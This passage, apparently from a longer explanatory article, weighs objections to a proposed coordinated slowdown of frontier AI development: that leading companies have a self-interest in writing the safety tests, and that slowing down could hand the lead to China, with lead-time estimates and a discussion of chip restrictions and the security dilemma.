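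The leading companies' self-interest doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. An established drug company, for example, may profit from the cost of clinical trials. But their self-interest is a good reason not to let the leading AI companies write the tests. Huamani reported a related objection from Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers suing them, who opposes letting "private self-serving agreements" between the companies control AI safety.

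### Whether coordination hands the lead to a less careful state

The other main objection is that a less careful state would overtake careful developers while they slowed down. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei partly agrees. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, prevent the theft of models and stop unauthorised distillation, so that democratic countries can slow down without losing their lead.

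He estimates that American developers are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers did not slow down, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, so a company could repeat it only a few times. In the earlier example, the 75-day waiting periods added 300 days over four generations, which could use up more than a six-month lead and nearly all of a 12-month one.

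These figures probably overstate the loss. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too if American companies released fewer of them. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, especially in advancing the frontier rather than catching up with it, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Alberto also thinks the West could slow down without losing its lead, because China is too far behind. But neither can be sure how fast Chinese developers would progress if they had nobody to follow.

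The measures that protect the lead may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposed coordination a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Global Times, another state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers. Both newspapers have an interest in opposing chip restrictions, but they are right that Amodei's second step excludes Chinese companies and that he wants the restrictions in place during that step.

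*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for neglecting the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step it considers defensive, another responds to it as a threat, and both end up in an arms race neither wanted. Chip restrictions could have this effect by convincing China's leaders that the United States wants to slow only their country down. They could also make China more willing to negotiate if a deal would ease them. The United States kept chip exports out of its September proposal, so the proposal did not test which effect is stronger.
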